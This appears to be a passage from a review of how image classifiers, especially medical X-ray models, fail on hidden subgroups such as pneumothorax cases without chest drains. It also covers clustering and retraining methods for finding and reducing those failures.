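Without replay, old classes come to resemble classes the network has never seen. Soon after training on CIFAR-100 moved to a new group of classes, the average representations of both the old classes and those not yet trained on had almost no component along the directions that separate the current classes. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, but the old classes can still differ from one another along the remaining directions.

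Lanzillotta and colleagues prove how that remaining difference fades under idealised conditions. They measure separability as the squared distance between two class means divided by the total variance within the two classes. For two forgotten classes, it scales as

1 / (β / v²ᵗ + 1)

where t is the number of training steps since collapse set in and β measures the size of the current classes' means. The factor v is 1 minus the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, vᵗ halves about every 139,000 steps. If β stays at 1, the first halving lowers the expression from 0.5 to 0.2. Weight decay thus gradually erases the old classes, although it also keeps β from growing, which would erase them faster.

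The probes in Sariyildiz and colleagues' benchmark also succeed on classes that the network never learned, so a successful probe on old classes doesn't prove that the network has retained what it learned about them. A fair test would compare old classes with equally difficult ones from later in the sequence, before the network is trained on them. If the probe did equally well on both, general features would be enough to explain its success.

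## Hidden subgroups found in practice

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which subclasses to look for because they had removed the labels themselves. In a hospital's collection of X-rays, the subclasses may be unknown. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ visually and clinically, and a classifier can score well overall while missing one of the rarer kinds. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognised subgroups which affect how well the classifier works and what happens to patients.

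### The chest drains

Their most worrying case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They tested a DenseNet-121 trained to recognise 14 conditions in CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and many patients in the collection already had a drain. The collection doesn't label drains, so the patients who have one are a subclass merged into "pneumothorax".

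A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

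The cases without a drain matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless. The network didn't rely on drains alone, or its AUC on cases without them would have been close to 0.5. But a hospital that trusted the overall AUC would overestimate how well the network finds patients who still need treatment.

The researchers then checked whether clustering could have found the drains. They ran k-means on the network's features for the pneumothorax images and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The radiologist had already found the drains, though Nguyen and Kornblith cite this as a case in which clustering revealed them. Someone who didn't know about the drains would still have had to look through the clusters and notice them.

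Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found the drains again by clustering, and also found something new. While looking at clusters from a classifier for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they suspected that ECG cables were involved, so they labelled 100 images from each of four clusters:

| Images with ECG cables | Cluster with worst performance | Cluster with best performance |
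|---|---|---|
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The classifier apparently treats cables as a sign of disease, which helps when the patient is ill and misleads it otherwise.

The drains also explain why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, which earlier researchers had suspected was due to anatomy. In CheXpert, another X-ray collection, the difference was no longer statistically significant once Olesen and colleagues gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set. However, they labeled drains in CXR14 and found them in 43% to 50% of pneumothorax patients, far below 80%. They warn that the samples and annotations may not be representative, so the size of the subgroup is less certain than its effect.

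### Clustering, then retraining

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced George, a method that uses clustering to reduce such errors. They first train a network on the coarse labels as usual. They then take the representations from its penultimate layer, reduce them to a few dimensions with UMAP and cluster each class separately.

Standard clustering often missed small groups, which is a serious problem because rare subclasses tend to have the most errors. One method therefore chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, splits the clusters further to look for small groups, and discards splits that seem spurious.

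Next, they train a new network with the clusters as groups. Instead of the average loss over all images, this network minimises

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, the sum covers the images in cluster g, and n_g is their number. Suppose one cluster contains 95% of the images. A network with a loss of 0.1 on that cluster and 2.0 on the other has an average loss of 0.195. A second network with losses of 0.25 and 0.3 has an average of about 0.25. Ordinary training prefers the first network, while George prefers the second because its worst loss is 0.3 instead of 2.0. The researchers also use accuracy on the worst cluster to decide which version of the network to keep.

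The researchers tested George on four datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and 95% of each kind are pictured on their usual background. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the researchers removed 95% of the eights. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and only 6% of the blond faces are men. ISIC consists of images of skin lesions.

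| Dataset | Worst subclass, ordinary training | Worst subclass, George | All images, ordinary training | All images, George |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |

The largest gain cited in the abstract, 22 points, came on Waterbirds when the images used to choose the final network included more of the rare combinations.

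On CelebA, the same kind of retraining with the true subclass labels reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst subclass, so the clusters were the main limitation. In every run, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but men sometimes made up as little as 14% of that cluster. Clustering representations from BiT, a network pretrained on a much larger collection, produced far purer clusters and raised accuracy on the worst subclass to 87.3%. On the other datasets, BiT did worse than the original representations.

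On ISIC, the most realistic test, George helped find subgroups but didn't improve the network's performance on them. Almost half of the benign lesions were photographed with a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise. In 70% of runs, clustering also divided the benign lesions without a patch. At least 77% of the images in one cluster had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy cases. Retraining left the AUC on biopsy cases at 0.876, and retraining with true labels didn't raise it either. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that a network neglects because they are rare from those that are inherently hard, and extra weight in training can help only with the first kind.

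### Subgroups without an accuracy gap

Neglected subgroups should show up in the representations. If two subclasses had the same distribution of penultimate representations, the final layer would be equally accurate on both. Any gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ.

Suppose a network correctly labels 95% of blond women and 40% of blond men. Someone who knows they are all blond could guess "woman" whenever the network is right and "man" whenever it is wrong. This would correctly identify 95% of the women and 60% of the men, an average of 77.5%, using only the network's answers.

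Yang and colleagues found that the classes they merged remained separable even when the network was equally accurate on both, and they contrast this result with Sohoni's. A search that looks only for clusters with many errors would miss such groups. This may not matter to someone who wants to reduce errors, but lists of known failures therefore leave out many of the distinctions a network represents.

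Clustering can also miss a subgroup even when the classifier is less accurate on it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried their clustering procedure on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.98 for abnormal images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. Yet both subgroups were spread fairly evenly between the clusters. Hardware cases made up 29% of the cluster with many errors and 26% of the one with few, while joint disease cases made up 12% and 8%.

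The published cases show that real classifiers can separate groups that nobody labelled, and that these groups can affect patients. They can't show how often subgroups remain undetected, because researchers report only the ones they find. These also tend to involve something easy to see, such as a tube, a cable or a coloured patch. Nguyen and Kornblith recovered natural subclasses poorly, which suggests that clustering would miss many subtler groups.

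Experts can label subclasses in advance instead of relying on clusters, though they can label only the subclasses they think of. When a radiologist did this for hip fractures, a network that detected 98.1% of all fractures was found to detect only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

### Recent searches without subgroup labels

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) searched for subgroups in chest X-rays and skin lesions, and found a group of 738 lesions on which a classifier was 5% accurate. The method clusters images using both the classifier's predictions and CLIP's representations. It doesn't use the classifier's inner layers, so a group it finds may reflect a distinction that CLIP represents but the classifier doesn't.

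*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) is the larger follow-up. It divided 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups and measured the share of enlarged hearts that a classifier detected in each. That share ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded traits such as age, sex and race.

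Some of that range comes from the method itself, which groups images partly by the classifier's predictions. In one group, the classifier called nearly every heart enlarged, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of the others. Any group selected for its positive predictions would show a similar pattern.

Another, more informative group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the classifier to do better on this group raised balanced accuracy on known pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%, but the test set had only 200 such images, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Several groups remained unexplained. For example, two groups of side-view X-rays had similar records, but the classifier's accuracy differed by 6 points between them.

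Clusters based on images alone are a poor substitute for missing records. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such clusters with recorded groups in collections of eye, skin and chest images. Normalised mutual information was only 0.08 to 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper's own method reached 0.43 to 0.68, but it first learns to predict characteristics such as age and image quality from a small set of images with records. The image-only clusters may still reflect real differences that the records leave out.

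Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that clustering a network's representations can miss the causes of failure because networks learn to ignore variations such as image noise. They instead cluster X-rays by each image's balance of coarse and fine patterns. A classifier's AUC varied more across these clusters than across random groups of the same sizes and disease rates, sometimes nearly twice as much.

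That comparison shows that these image properties are related to errors, but it does not rule out traces of the failures in the network's layers. By Sohoni's argument, there must be some if accuracy differs. For example, if blur hides the signs of disease, the network may represent a blurred X-ray of a sick patient like a sharp X-ray of a healthy one. The error would then be visible in the representation, but the blur that caused it might not be.

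People also have to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. *LADDER* (2024) criticises two earlier methods for often producing incoherent groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) prefers small, uniform groups to one large group, because a known failure such as blond men may combine several distinct problems. In the user study *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different people explained the same group differently, and a description that fitted most of the group's images didn't always identify other images the model failed on. Explanations therefore need a separate test, such as balancing the drains between men and women.

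### Retraining with the wrong groups

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show why retraining with men and women as the groups can fail to fix a gap between them. They built datasets with two groups, such as men and women, in which an irrelevant feature, such as a pacemaker, matched the label in 95% of images from one group and 80% from the other. They then tested networks on images where the feature and the label were unrelated.

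Giving one sex more weight can't solve this problem. Whatever the weights, the feature still matches the label in 80% to 95% of the training data, so the network can keep relying on it. If the groups are instead combinations of feature and label, reweighting can bring the match down to 50%.

In the experiments, good groupings raised AUC by more than 0.07 and bad ones lowered it by up to 0.08. The groups with the visible accuracy gap did harm in 10 of 16 experiments, and random groups usually did too. Moderate errors in the right grouping mattered less. Two of the retraining methods did worse once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but they still beat ordinary training. This may help explain why George's very impure clusters were useful.

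Groups inferred from images can also help one retraining method and hurt another. Li and colleagues used their inferred groups with five methods on three datasets. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. It fell from 77.7% to 74.5% on chest X-rays with a method that retrains only the final layer, and balanced accuracy fell from 89.5% to 81.0%.

Retraining only the final layer can work because the earlier layers often represent both the useful feature and the misleading one, such as the bird and its background. Hill and colleagues found that retraining helps rare groups mainly when the retraining images are better balanced across groups than the original training set. When the balance was the same, retraining did not help.
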